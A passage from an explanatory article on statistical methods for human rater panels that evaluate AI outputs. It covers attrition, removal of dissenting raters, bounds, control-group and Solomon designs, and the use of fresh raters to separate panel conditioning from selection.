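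Weighting also fails if the developer uses the wrong characteristics. If age were unrelated to which raters returned, weighting by age would leave the average at 5.6. Frankel and Hillygus's findings matter in practice because surveys commonly weight by a few demographic characteristics and assume that these account for all the bias.

Even correct weights make the result less precise, because a few raters represent many. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In this example, the 600 returners provide about as much information as 450 equally weighted raters. If only five of the exhausted raters had returned, each would have to represent 100 people, and one careless rater could noticeably change the result. If none had returned, weighting could not have made up for their absence.

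### Raters removed for disagreeing

Some raters disappear because the project removes them. In the longer of two experiments in *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (2025), 43 of 150 participants didn't finish. Twenty had stopped responding, and the researchers removed the other 23 for repeatedly failing attention checks. If a developer reports only the total, readers can't tell how many raters quit and how many the project removed.

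An attention check, such as an instruction to click a particular button, has little to do with what a rater thinks of an output, but removing people because their ratings disagree with others' selects on the outcome itself. In *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024), workers rated how plausible events were. The researchers assumed that events described in Wikipedia were plausible and excluded workers who disagreed more than 75% of the time. They then kept only workers whose ratings overlapped sufficiently with other people's. These rules remove spammers, but also careful people with an unusual idea of what is plausible.

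Suppose that 700 of 1,000 raters prefer short answers and 300 prefer detailed ones, and the developer removes half of those 300 for low agreement. The share preferring short answers rises from 70% to 82% (700 of 850), and the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree rises from 58% to 71%. The panel seems to have reached a clearer view, although every remaining rater judges as before.

Agreement can rise because dissenting annotators or their labels are removed, or because guidelines improve, as appears to have happened in the study of peer reviews. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, goes too far when it argues that high agreement requires such removal. But the agreement figure alone doesn't show whether the guidelines became clearer or the panel became narrower.

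Dissenting labels are often reasonable. For *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert examined 100 posts on which annotators had disagreed about sexism and judged 76% of the disagreements valid. Most arose because several labels were defensible. This is one expert's opinion of one dataset, but it suggests that a rule that filters out disagreement would discard much sound judgement as well as noise.

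Checking the results with and without a rater who disagrees with the others is a sensible precaution. In *VEATIC* (2023), people tracked emotions in videos, and one annotator's ratings correlated only weakly with everyone else's. The consensus ratings with and without that person had a correlation of 0.999, so the researchers kept the annotator. However, one person rarely changes the consensus of a large group, so a developer who plans to remove 50 raters should test the effect of removing all 50 together.

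If the developer removes every rater whose agreement is below 60%, weighting can't correct for the loss, because no rater with similar agreement remains to represent those removed. Comparing the remaining raters' agreement before and after the cut-off can also mislead, because of regression to the mean. With the earlier figures (average agreement of 75% and a reliability of 0.6), raters who pass the cut-off with an average agreement of 81% should average only 78.6% next time, and the developer may think that their work has deteriorated.

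Unlike raters who quit, removed raters may still be willing to work. The developer can leave their choices out of the training data but keep paying them to rate the anchor outputs, so the panel used to measure change stays intact.

### Worst-case bounds

Developers can also calculate how far the missing ratings could move the result, without assuming anything about why people left. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 raters remain and 60% of them, or 360 people, prefer answer B. B's share of the whole panel must then lie between 36% (360/1,000), if none of the 400 who left would have chosen B, and 76% (760/1,000), if all of them would have.

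The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the panel is missing. Starting with 10,000 raters and losing 4,000 would give the same range, so only better retention can narrow it.

For scores, the developer fills in the lowest and then the highest point on the scale for the missing raters. In the constructed example, the whole panel's average at the second wave lies between 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.76 and 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.16, so it could have fallen by 1.24 points since the first wave or risen by 1.16. Ratings have fixed limits, but *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022), which analysed the value of families' farm animals, had to use the highest value that any respondent reported, about $59,304, as its upper limit.

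Bounds this wide often can't settle the question. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing data in 1953 and gave them up because they were so conservative. Manski later applied them to causal effects.

Modest assumptions can make the bounds much more useful. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) shows how the bounds narrow if only some of the missing data are missing for reasons related to the outcome. Suppose that at most half of the 400 leavers left because of their views, and the other 200 would have chosen B at the stayers' rate of 60%. Those 200 would add 120 votes for B, and the range would become 48% to 68%. If the developer can also assume that leavers liked B no more than stayers did, the upper limit falls to 60%.

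The developer can also calculate how different the leavers would have to be from the raters who stayed to overturn the conclusion. B has a majority in the whole panel if more than 140 of the 400 leavers, or 35%, prefer it. If the share of leavers who chose B before they left was close to 35%, the developer shouldn't claim that most of the panel prefers B.

The bounds account only for missing ratings. They don't correct for conditioning. If some raters ignore new guidelines, the bounds also don't show how the guidelines affect the raters who follow them. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) makes the corresponding point about trials in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment.

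Developers can sometimes replace these assumptions with data by persuading some of the raters who left to return. After the fifth wave of the election panel, researchers offered $30 or $50 to 100 randomly chosen dropouts. This worked well enough that they extended the offer to everyone who had left. By the 21st wave, only 30% of the original participants were missing, slightly fewer than at the fifth wave.

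## Control groups and randomised first ratings

Even if every rater returns, a rise in scores doesn't show that the intervention caused it. Suppose a panel gives a fixed set of outputs an average of 5.0, takes a training course, and gives the same outputs an average of 6.0 a month later. The course may have changed how the raters judge, but so may practice at rating or using other AI models in the meantime. If the developer picked them for the course because their scores were low, regression to the mean would raise their average even without the course.

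To estimate what would have happened without the course, the developer needs a control group that does everything except take the course. According to McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, behavioural scientists began using control groups about a century ago because they had noticed that testing people before an intervention could itself change the later results.

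### Difference-in-differences

Suppose the developer randomly assigns half the panel to the course and half to a control arm. Both arms average 5.0 at wave 1. At wave 2, the trained arm averages 6.0 and the control arm 5.5. The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in one arm minus the change in the other:

(6.0 − 5.0) − (5.5 − 5.0) = 0.5

We can write each change as a sum, where "outside change" is whatever would have happened to the raters without either the course or the first rating:

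- change in the trained arm = outside change + effect of the course + conditioning with the course
- change in the control arm = outside change + conditioning without the course

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the effect of the course plus any difference in conditioning between the arms. Random assignment makes outside change equal in both arms on average, so it cancels. Without random assignment, the developer has to assume that both arms would have changed by the same amount without the course, which is false if, for example, only the lowest scorers took it.

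Random assignment does not guarantee that conditioning cancels between the arms, because the effect of the first rating may depend on whether raters take the course. Raters who have struggled to score an ambiguous answer may pay more attention when the course covers that kind of answer. Or they may learn less from the course because they already practised at wave 1. Everyone in a two-arm trial gives a first rating, so the results can't show either effect.

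With random assignment, the developer could also ignore wave 1 and compare the arms at wave 2, which here gives the same 0.5. Subtracting first scores removes stable differences between raters but adds the random error of the first wave. If scores have variance σ² at both waves and correlate at r, the variance of a rater's change is 2σ²(1 − r), which is smaller than σ² only if r is above 0.5. Analysis of covariance, which adjusts for the first score only as far as it predicts the second, reduces the variance to σ²(1 − r²). At r = 0.6, the variances are σ² for wave 2 alone, 0.8σ² for changes and 0.64σ² for analysis of covariance, so analysis of covariance needs about a third fewer raters than wave 2 alone for the same precision.

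### Solomon's four groups

In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that can detect unequal conditioning. The developer randomly decides who takes the course and, separately, who rates at wave 1. Everyone rates at wave 2. In this constructed example, the top row contains the two arms from above:

| Average at wave 2 | Course | No course | Effect of the course |
|---|---|---|---|
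| Rated at wave 1 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Did not rate at wave 1 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Conditioning | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The course raised scores by 0.5 points among people who had rated before and by 0.3 among people who hadn't. The 0.2-point difference is sensitisation: the first rating made raters more responsive to the course. Conditioning raised scores by 0.4 points with the course and 0.2 without it, so it didn't fully cancel in the difference-in-differences estimate.

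The four groups also explain the trained arm's full rise from 5.0 to 6.0. Because assignment was random, the people who skipped wave 1 would have averaged about 5.0 then too. The group with neither a first rating nor the course averaged 5.3 at wave 2, so outside change accounts for 0.3 points of the rise. Ordinary conditioning accounts for another 0.2, the effect of the course for 0.3 and sensitisation for 0.2. Without a control group, a developer might have credited the course with the full point.

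The relevant estimate is 0.3 if the course will be given to new recruits before they rate anything, but 0.5 is probably closer for people already on the panel.

There is little evidence on how common sensitisation is. McCambridge's team found ten Solomon studies of behaviour outside the laboratory, mostly in health education, and concluded that they were too few and too weak to settle the question. The clearest case was a Norwegian trial of training for peer sex education, which asked students whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex. Among students who had filled in a questionnaire beforehand, 70% of those trained had used one, compared with 51% of those untrained. Among students who had not filled one in, the figures were 43% and 52%. The effect of training was about 28 percentage points higher after a questionnaire, but one group had only 49 students, and a 95% interval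 calculated from the trial's counts runs from about 7 to 49 points. Dropout also seems to have differed between the groups, and the pattern was weaker and no longer significant after a year.

A study of cervical cancer screening among Cherokee women found a difference in the opposite direction. Health education raised attendance by 6 points among women whom researchers had interviewed first and by 13 points among the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a first measurement can plausibly weaken an intervention's effect if the measurement has already produced some of that effect.

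### The cost of four groups

Sensitisation is hard to measure because it is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes the random error of all four groups. With the same total number of raters, its standard error is twice that of a comparison between two arms. Suppose raters' average scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. A two-arm trial then needs about 126 raters for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.5-point effect at the usual 5% level. A Solomon trial needs about 3,140 for the same chance of detecting the 0.2 points of sensitisation.

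Small samples can also leave groups uneven from the start. In *The Dual Impact of Pretest Sensitisation and the Cognitive Acceleration Through Science*, one of the four groups had only nine students. The two groups that took the first test averaged 9.61 and 7.86 before the programme began. The groups that skipped the test could have been just as uneven, but they have no first scores to check.

Researchers often analyse the design in two steps. *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults*, for example, first tested whether the effect of the decision aid depended on whether participants had completed the earlier questionnaire. If it didn't, the plan was to pool all four groups. One way to pool, described in MRC CBU's *Solomon's four group design*, is to test the intervention separately in people with and without a first measurement and then combine the two p-values. This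 recovers much of the statistical power lost by splitting the sample.

But the first step will usually miss moderate sensitisation. With 400 raters in the constructed example, the test would detect it only about 17% of the time. When it didn't, the developer would usually pool the groups and report an effect of about 0.4 points, which is too high for new recruits and too low for the existing panel. Reporting both effects with their margins of error would be better.

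*Disaster Medicine Training for Medical Students in Lebanon* concluded that a test before the course had not affected later scores, based on p-values of 0.40 just after the course and 0.64 a month later. But a high p-value doesn't confirm that the test had no effect. After a month, students who had taken the test averaged 1.4 points lower than the others in the classroom course and 1.8 points lower in the online course, though these gaps may be due to chance. Every group also took a course, so the comparison couldn't show whether the test changed a course's effect.

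### Crossovers, matched outputs and random subsets

A developer who can't afford four large groups can get more information from each rater with a crossover design, in which everyone works under both conditions in random order. Suppose half the raters use the ordinary interface at wave 1 and a version with a checklist at wave 2, and their average rating rises from 5.0 to 5.6. The other half start with the checklist, and their average falls from 5.4 to 5.2. If the checklist adds c points and scores drift by d points between waves, then d + c = 0.6 and d − c = −0.2. The checklist therefore adds 0.4 points and the drift is 0.2.

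The calculation assumes that the checklist stops affecting raters once it is removed. If raters who started with it keep half of its effect, their second average will be 5.4 instead of 5.2, and the estimate will fall to (0.6 − 0) / 2 = 0.3. Researchers call this lasting effect carry-over. A break between waves helps if the effect fades, as fatigue does, but raters can't unlearn training, so crossovers suit changes to an interface better than training or new guidelines. Comparing only the wave-1 averages avoids carry-over and gives 5.4 − 5.0 = 0.4, but loses the advantage of comparing each rater with themselves.

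Using different outputs at each wave stops raters from repeating scores they remember, but it is hard to guarantee that the two sets are of equal quality. The developer can correct for any difference by giving half the raters set X first and set Y second, and the other half the reverse. If Y is really 0.3 points better, the measured change will be 0.3 too high for the first half and 0.3 too low for the second, so the errors cancel when the two changes are averaged. This design does not remove the effect of practice.

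To measure the effect of having seen particular outputs, the developer can ask each rater to score a random half of them at wave 1 and all of them at wave 2. If repeated outputs then average 5.6 and new ones 5.5, having scored an output before raises its later score by 0.1. The comparison is precise because the same person scores both halves on the same day. It can't measure the effect of general practice, though, because practice affects both halves equally. The developer can also test whether an early question about accuracy makes raters stricter about it later. A random half of the raters score accuracy at wave 1 while the rest score tone, and everyone scores both at wave 2.

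### When the arms lose different raters

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but attrition can make them differ later. Suppose a developer assigns 1,000 raters to clearer guidelines and 1,000 to the old ones, and 800 of the first group and 720 of the second return. The new guidelines don't change anyone's scores, but because of them, 80 frustrated raters stay who would otherwise have left. If those 80 average 4.0 and everyone else who returns averages 5.5, the new-guidelines arm will average (720 × 5.5 + 80 × 4.0) / 800 = 5.35, compared with 5.5 in the other arm. The new guidelines will seem to have lowered scores by 0.15 points.

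Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to bound the error. He was studying whether Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised hourly wages. The programme had run a randomised trial, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme also affected who had a job.

Lee's method estimates the effect on people whose outcome the researcher would observe in either arm. For the developer, these are the raters who would return under either set of guidelines. The old-guidelines arm contains only such people, if we assume that the new guidelines never drive anyone away. The new-guidelines arm also contains the extra raters, and their share of it is:

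(0.80 − 0.72) / 0.80 = 10%

The developer can't tell which 80 of the 800 are extra, but can calculate the highest and lowest possible averages for the other 720. Dropping the 80 lowest scorers gives the highest, and dropping the 80 highest scorers gives the lowest.

Now suppose the 800 average 5.6, the lowest 80 average 3.6 and the highest 80 average 6.8. The old-guidelines arm averages 5.3.

| Raters dropped from the new-guidelines arm | Average of the other 720 | Effect of the new guidelines |
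|---|---|---|
| Highest 80 | 5.47 | +0.17 |
| Lowest 80 | 5.82 | +0.52 |

Ignoring sampling error, Lee's bounds imply that the new guidelines raised scores by 0.17 to 0.52 points among people who would return under either set of guidelines. Worst-case bounds on a 7-point scale would run from −1.10 to +1.78, but these cover the whole panel, including people who would leave under either set.

The width of Lee's bounds depends on the gap in retention between the arms, not on how many people are missing in total. About 90 weeks into the Job Corps trial, wages were missing for around 54% of people, but employment was nearly equal in the two arms, and Lee put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%. By the end of the fourth year, Lee could rule out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. Worst-case bounds then ran from about −75% to 80%.

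### If the intervention keeps some raters and drives others away

Trimming assumes monotonicity, meaning that the intervention affects retention in only one direction. This assumption can easily fail. For example, detailed guidelines might persuade confused newcomers to stay but irritate experienced raters into leaving. If the two groups are equally large, retention will be the same in both arms, so the developer will trim nobody and unknowingly compare different kinds of people.

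Lee notes that the assumption can't be tested from outcomes and retention alone. When retention is equal, the developer can check whether the raters who remain in each arm had similar experience and first scores. A difference would be a reason to doubt the assumption, but similarity wouldn't prove it.

Semenova (2020), in *Better Lee Bounds*, argues that monotonicity fails for Job Corps as a whole, which was Lee's own example, and develops bounds that require it only among people with the same background characteristics. A developer could apply the same idea by trimming newcomers from the new-guidelines arm, where more of them stayed, and experienced raters from the other arm. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, replaces strict monotonicity with a probabilistic version and adds an assumption about the shape of the outcome distribution.

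Without monotonicity, bounds are still possible if retention in the two arms adds up to more than 100%, as Lee explains, citing Zhang and Rubin. In our example, 20% of the new-guidelines arm left, so at most 20% of all raters would stay only under the old guidelines. They could make up as much as 0.20/0.72 = 28% of those remaining in the old-guidelines arm. Similarly, 28% of the old-guidelines arm left, so up to 0.28/0.80 = 35% of those remaining under the new guidelines might have left under the old ones. The developer has to trim both arms by these shares, in opposite directions, which makes the bounds much wider.

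### Teaching people to follow a preference rule

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used control groups to test interventions on people who provide feedback for training AI. An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume a rule for how they choose, called a preference model. Researchers usually look for a model that fits people's choices, but this team tried to get people to choose in ways that fit a given model.

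Participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, loses points for each move and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. A rule called partial return favours the route that has scored more points so far, while a rule called regret favours the route that loses less compared with the best possible play. The rules disagree when a vehicle collects a coin while heading the wrong way.

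The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to an intervention aimed at one of the rules. Some saw each route's points or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these and practised choosing by it, and another group did the same training before judging routes in a different game. The last intervention changed only the wording of the question.

| Intervention | Rule | People (intervention / control) | Control choices that fit the rule | Intervention choices that fit the rule |
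|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
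| New wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Every intervention moved choices towards partial return, but the results for regret were mixed. People in the control arms already followed regret more closely, which left less room for improvement. People who trained on regret and then moved to a new game also found it harder to concentrate than those who trained on partial return. In a version of the game with an element of chance, new wording did not significantly change how often choices fitted the intended rule.

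The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest, because the significance tests treat every choice as a separate observation even though just ten people made the roughly 500 choices in each training arm.

Exclusion rates also differed between arms. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the game or preferred a disastrous route, and recruited replacements until each training arm had ten people. They removed 9 of 19 people from the control arm, 9 of 19 from the partial-return arm and 1 of 11 from the regret arm. With 91% of the regret arm kept and 53% of the control arm, Lee's formula would trim 42% of the regret arm, or about four of its ten people. The 6.6-point gain for regret could therefore reflect who remained. The partial-return and control arms had the same exclusion rate, so unequal exclusion rates can't explain the 21.8-point gain for partial return.

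### Changed judgement or compliance

The control arms show that the interventions affected people's answers, at least for partial return, but not that anyone's judgement changed. The researchers asked the control arm "Which path do you prefer?", but after training they asked the partial-return arm which path had the highest score so far. A person can answer the second question correctly while preferring the other path.

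Some participants probably applied the rule they were taught without always agreeing with it. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained on partial return averaged 4.2 and those trained on regret averaged 6.3. The new-wording experiment has a similar problem, because asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" is different from asking which path someone prefers. The experiment with on-screen figures comes closer to a test of judgement, because everyone answered the same question and nobody told participants to use the figures, though people may have assumed that they were supposed to.

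Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set out to change only how people express what they value, and for that purpose compliance may be enough. If people reliably report which route has scored more, an algorithm that assumes they do can work out how many points each event is worth. Training people on either rule before a new game meant that the algorithm more often learned to play that game well. In the original game, training on partial return didn't help, apparently in part because the data had too few pairs in which one route ended early.

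The training experiment changed both the training and the wording of the question, so a developer can't tell from it whether a course has changed raters' judgement. The developer could separate the two effects by randomly assigning both the training and the wording, which again makes four groups. If trained raters follow the rule only when the question mentions it, they are complying. If they also follow it when asked simply which output they prefer, the training has affected more than their reading of the question, though they may still be giving the answer they think the developer wants.

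Each of these experiments took place in a single session, so they can't show whether any effect lasted. A stronger test would be to invite both arms back weeks later and ask them the neutral question about new outputs, without reminding them of the course.

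## Using fresh raters to separate conditioning from attrition

Solomon's design requires keeping a random group of people out of the first wave. A developer who didn't do this can still recruit fresh raters at wave 2, but attrition as well as conditioning can then make the stayers' scores differ from the fresh raters' scores.

Survey researchers originally used refreshment samples to replace people who had left, as Deng, Hillygus and colleagues explain in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013). In the constructed example from the first section, a developer could add 400 fresh raters, who average 5.1, to the 600 stayers, who average 5.6. The panel would be back to 1,000 people, but its average of 5.4 would describe neither the experienced raters nor the new ones, so fresh raters are more informative as a separate group.

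### What the gap contains

The stayers score 0.5 points higher than the fresh raters at wave 2. This gap has two parts:

stayers' average − fresh raters' average = conditioning among the stayers + selection difference

The selection difference is how far the stayers' average would have been above the whole original panel's at wave 2 if nobody had rated before. To see why the two parts add up to the gap, let x be the average that the stayers would have given at wave 2 without the earlier wave. Then:

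5.6 − 5.1 = (5.6 − x) + (x − 5.1)

The first bracket is conditioning, by definition. The second is the selection difference, provided that the whole original panel would also have averaged 5.1 if rating for the first time at wave 2. Nobody can observe x. The gap is all conditioning if x is 5.1 and all selection if x is 5.6. x could also be 5.8, which would mean that conditioning lowered the stayers' scores by 0.2 points and selection added 0.7.

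The fresh raters' scores show that 0.1 points (5.1 − 5.0) of the 0.6-point rise in the recorded average is real change, including the response to the new guidelines. The developer still has to divide the other 0.5 between conditioning and attrition.

All of this depends on the fresh raters being comparable to the original panel. If the developer recruits them from another platform or gives them a longer tutorial, the gap will also reflect that difference. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) shows that comparing old and new groups measures only the sum of conditioning and any difference between the groups. The developer should therefore recruit and instruct fresh raters in the same way as the original panel and check that the two groups had similar backgrounds when they joined, although people with similar backgrounds may still judge differently.

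### Attrition without conditioning

Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (1998), in *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples*, showed how much can be learned about attrition from a fresh sample. Suppose that 360 of the 600 stayers prefer answer B to answer A at wave 2, while the fresh raters split evenly. If the original 1,000 would also have split evenly, 500 of them prefer B, so 140 of the 400 leavers must prefer B. Without the fresh sample, the developer would know only that between 0 and 400 leavers prefer B.

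The developer still can't tell how many of those 140 had chosen B at wave 1. Deng and colleagues explain the problem by counting. Raters fall into eight groups, depending on which of two choices they make at each wave and whether they stay or leave. The panel shows the sizes of the four groups that stayed. For the leavers, the developer knows the total, how many chose B at wave 1 and, from the fresh raters, how many would choose B now. Those seven facts aren't enough to work out the sizes of all eight groups.

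Hirano's team supply the missing fact by assuming that each choice affects the odds of staying separately:

log odds of staying = a + b × first choice + c × second choice

A choice counts as 1 for B and 0 for A. If c is zero, second-wave choices are missing at random given the first choice. The fresh sample lets the developer estimate c, which they would have to assume if they had only the panel. Deng and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 panel members and 5,000 fresh respondents. The true value of c was 1.3 and the average estimate was 1.31. But when they broke the formula by making staying depend on the combination of the two answers, the estimates were substantially biased.

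The method also assumes there is no conditioning. Suppose having rated before moved 60 stayers from A to B. Only 300 of the 600 stayers would otherwise have preferred B, so 200 of the 400 leavers must have preferred it. Half of each group would then have preferred B, so attrition would have had no effect on the result. A developer who used Hirano's method would wrongly conclude that only 140 leavers preferred B, and would blame attrition for a shift that came entirely from conditioning.

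### Bounds that allow for both

*Can I Use a Panel?* (Das, Toepoel and van Soest, 2007) allowed for conditioning and attrition together, using an internet panel that represents the Dutch population. In February 2004, 1,734 members were asked whether they had heard of Stichting Pensioenkijker, a foundation that informs people about pensions, and 7.6% said yes. A year later, 89.3% of the 1,734 answered again, and 16.5% of those who did said yes. Among 701 people answering for the first time that year, 11.3% said yes.

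Selection can't explain the whole 5.2-point gap. If the first-time answers represent the population, 11.3% of the original group would have known the foundation without the earlier question. Even if all of those people stayed, they would make up only 11.3 / 89.3 = 12.6% of the stayers, so at least 3.9 points of the gap must be conditioning. The upper limit is 15.9 points, which would apply if nearly everyone who knew the foundation without the earlier question had left. The lower limit is significantly above zero, so regardless of why people left, there is good evidence that being asked about the foundation led some people to find out about it.

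It was possible because few people left. Away from the extremes, the width of the range is the share lost divided by the share retained, so it is 12 points at 10.7% attrition and 67 points at 40%. In the example with answers A and B, conditioning could have moved the stayers anywhere from 23 points away from B to 43 points towards it. Even moderate attrition can leave it unclear whether conditioning occurred. When Das and colleagues asked whether people knew what campylobacter was, 18.8% left before the second survey. The gap was 6.2 points and the range for conditioning was 1.1 to 24.3, but after allowing for sampling error, the lower limit could have been zero.

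With further assumptions about attrition, they found significant conditioning in three of four knowledge questions. The exception was a question about salmonella whose answer 97% of people knew at the start. None of the ten questions about attitudes, behaviour, personal circumstances or expectations showed a significant effect, but this is weak evidence that conditioning was absent. For eight of the ten, the standard error was above two percentage points, so the study could easily have missed an effect of three or four points. The published version, *Nonparametric tests of panel conditioning and attrition bias in panel surveys* (2011), reports the same pattern for two household panels. If ratings of AI outputs behave similarly, conditioning should be easiest to find in ratings of things people can look up between waves, such as whether a claim is accurate.

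### The effects that the data permit

Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, works out exactly which conditioning effects are compatible with a fresh sample when attrition can take any form. The paper assumes that conditioning is deterministic, so raters who would have given the same score without the earlier wave still give matching scores after it. It also assumes that conditioning preserves order, so a rater who would have scored higher than another still does. Both assumptions hold if, for example, everyone becomes half a point harsher, or all scores move a third of the way towards the middle of the scale.

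To test a possible effect, the developer undoes it in the stayers' scores and checks whether the result fits within the fresh raters' scores:

p × q(y) ≤ f(y) for every score y

In this formula, p is the share of the panel that stayed, f(y) is how common score y is among fresh raters, and q(y) is how common it would have been among stayers without the effect. (For scores on a continuous scale, f and q are densities.)

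Suppose 60% of the panel stayed and 20% of fresh raters average below 4. A developer considers an effect that implies 40% of the stayers would have averaged below 4 if they hadn't rated before. Those stayers would make up 0.6 × 40% = 24% of the original panel, but going by the fresh raters, only 20% of the panel would have averaged below 4. So the developer can rule this effect out. Okubo proves that if an effect passes this test at every score, some pattern of attrition would produce exactly the same data, so those data can't rule it out without another assumption.

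The assumption about conditioning is strong. It fails if some raters remember their old scores and others don't, or if practice makes some stricter and others more lenient. But we can bound the average effect without it. At the extremes, the stayers could be the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring 60% of the population. If fresh raters' scores are roughly normal, with an average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest 60% average 5.74 and the lowest 60% average 4.46. The stayers averaged 5.6, so conditioning changed their scores by between −0.14 and +1.14 points on average, and we can't be sure that it raised them. If 80% had stayed and the averages had been the same, the range would be +0.15 to +0.85.

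Assuming that conditioning shifts everyone by the same amount narrows the range further. In Okubo's simulations with 80% retention, the range was at most 0.26 standard deviations wide, compared with 0.70 for the average effect without that assumption. But this narrower range is hard to calculate from real samples, because often only very high or very low scores can rule out small shifts, and few people give such scores. In one simulation, the true range was a single point, but the calculated range was about 0.25 standard deviations wide on average.

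Following the same raters for more waves doesn't narrow the range by itself. Okubo shows that their later scores, dropout records and answers to background questions help only if the developer assumes some connection between attrition at different times. Comparing subgroups can help if conditioning affects them equally. In the earlier weighting example, 90% of the raters who found the task manageable returned. If fresh raters answer the same question about the task, the developer can apply the bounds separately to those who found it manageable, where low attrition leaves much less room for error.

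When stayers' pairwise choices include both A and B, the formula becomes a test for whether conditioning is present. The only deterministic effect that preserves order is then no effect, because any other would leave one answer unused. In the earlier example, stayers who chose B made up 36% of the original panel, well below the 50% of fresh raters who chose B, so there may have been no conditioning. If only 30% of fresh raters had chosen B, attrition alone couldn't explain the difference.

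### The entry-wave correction

To get a single answer, the developer has to estimate the selection difference from something they can observe. The simplest choice is the difference at the first wave, when nobody had rated before. The entry-wave correction assumes that the stayers, who were 0.3 points above the whole panel then, would still have been 0.3 points above it at wave 2 without conditioning:

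conditioning = 5.6 − (5.3 − 5.0) − 5.1 = 0.2

This completes the decomposition of the running example.

| Component | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine change | 5.1 − 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Conditioning | 5.6 − 0.3 − 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Attrition | 5.3 − 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Apparent change | 5.6 − 5.0 | 0.6 |

Only a sixth of the rise on the developer's dashboard reflects a real change in judgement. The developer can calculate this without an extra wave because the first-wave scores already exist. Das and colleagues used the same calculation for yes-or-no questions. Van Landeghem adapted their method in *A Test Based on Panel Refreshments for Panel Conditioning* (2014) to check whether trends in people's reported wellbeing were real.

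In the running example, however, the developer revised the guidelines between waves, and stayers and leavers might have responded differently to the change. If the new guidelines favor qualities that stayers like more than leavers do, the stayers' advantage could grow from 0.3 to 0.4 points for reasons unrelated to conditioning. The true conditioning effect would then be 0.1 points, and the correction would overstate it.

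The correction also fails if raters' moods affect whether they return. Someone who enjoyed the first session may have scored generously that day and been more willing to come back. Suppose 0.1 of the stayers' 0.3-point advantage came from good moods. That part would have disappeared by wave 2 through regression to the mean, leaving a selection difference of 0.2. Conditioning would then be 0.3, which the correction would understate.

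### Survival matching

Survival matching uses the fresh raters to estimate how stayers differ from everyone else. The developer invites the fresh raters back for a third wave and averages the wave-2 scores of those who return. Suppose this average is 5.35. It estimates what the original stayers would have scored at wave 2 if they had never rated before. They actually averaged 5.6, so the estimate of conditioning is 5.6 − 5.35 = 0.25.

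Halpern-Manners made this kind of comparison in the General Social Survey by including only people who had completed at least two interviews. The method allows for stayers and leavers responding differently to new guidelines, because it measures the difference between them at wave 2. But it assumes the same kinds of people stay each time. If the developer cuts pay after wave 2, the fresh raters who return may be unusually enthusiastic, which would make them a poor substitute for the original stayers.

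Moods bias this method too. After rating at wave 2, the fresh raters decide whether to return, so those who come back are more likely to have been in a good mood when they gave the scores that the developer uses. The original stayers decided to return after wave 1, so their choice doesn't depend on their mood at wave 2. The 5.35 is therefore too high as an estimate of what the original stayers would have scored, and the estimate of conditioning is too low. Okubo shows that if moods affect attrition in the same way at every wave, the error is the same size as in the entry-wave correction. Requiring both groups to have completed the same number of interviews doesn't prevent this error.

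### Symmetric survival matching

Symmetric survival matching solves the mood problem by comparing the wave-2 scores of original raters who return for wave 3 with those of fresh raters who return for waves 3 and 4. Everyone in both groups has decided to come back twice, including once just after giving the wave-2 scores. If moods affect every decision equally, their effects cancel.

This takes two more waves and leaves fewer raters in each group. It also measures conditioning only among original raters who stay for a third wave, who may respond to it differently from those who leave after the second. Like ordinary survival matching, it fails if the kinds of people who stay change from one wave to the next.

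Okubo compared the three methods in simulations with an average conditioning effect of about 0.19 points. High scorers were more likely to leave, the opposite of the running example, so the errors caused by moods were positive instead of negative.

| What affects who leaves | No correction | Entry-wave correction | Survival matching | Symmetric survival matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting traits, equally at every wave | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
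| Lasting traits, more strongly in earlier waves | −0.28 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Traits and temporary states such as mood | −0.13 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Traits more strongly in earlier waves, and temporary states | −0.29 | +0.08 | +0.01 | −0.06 |

(Average error in points.)

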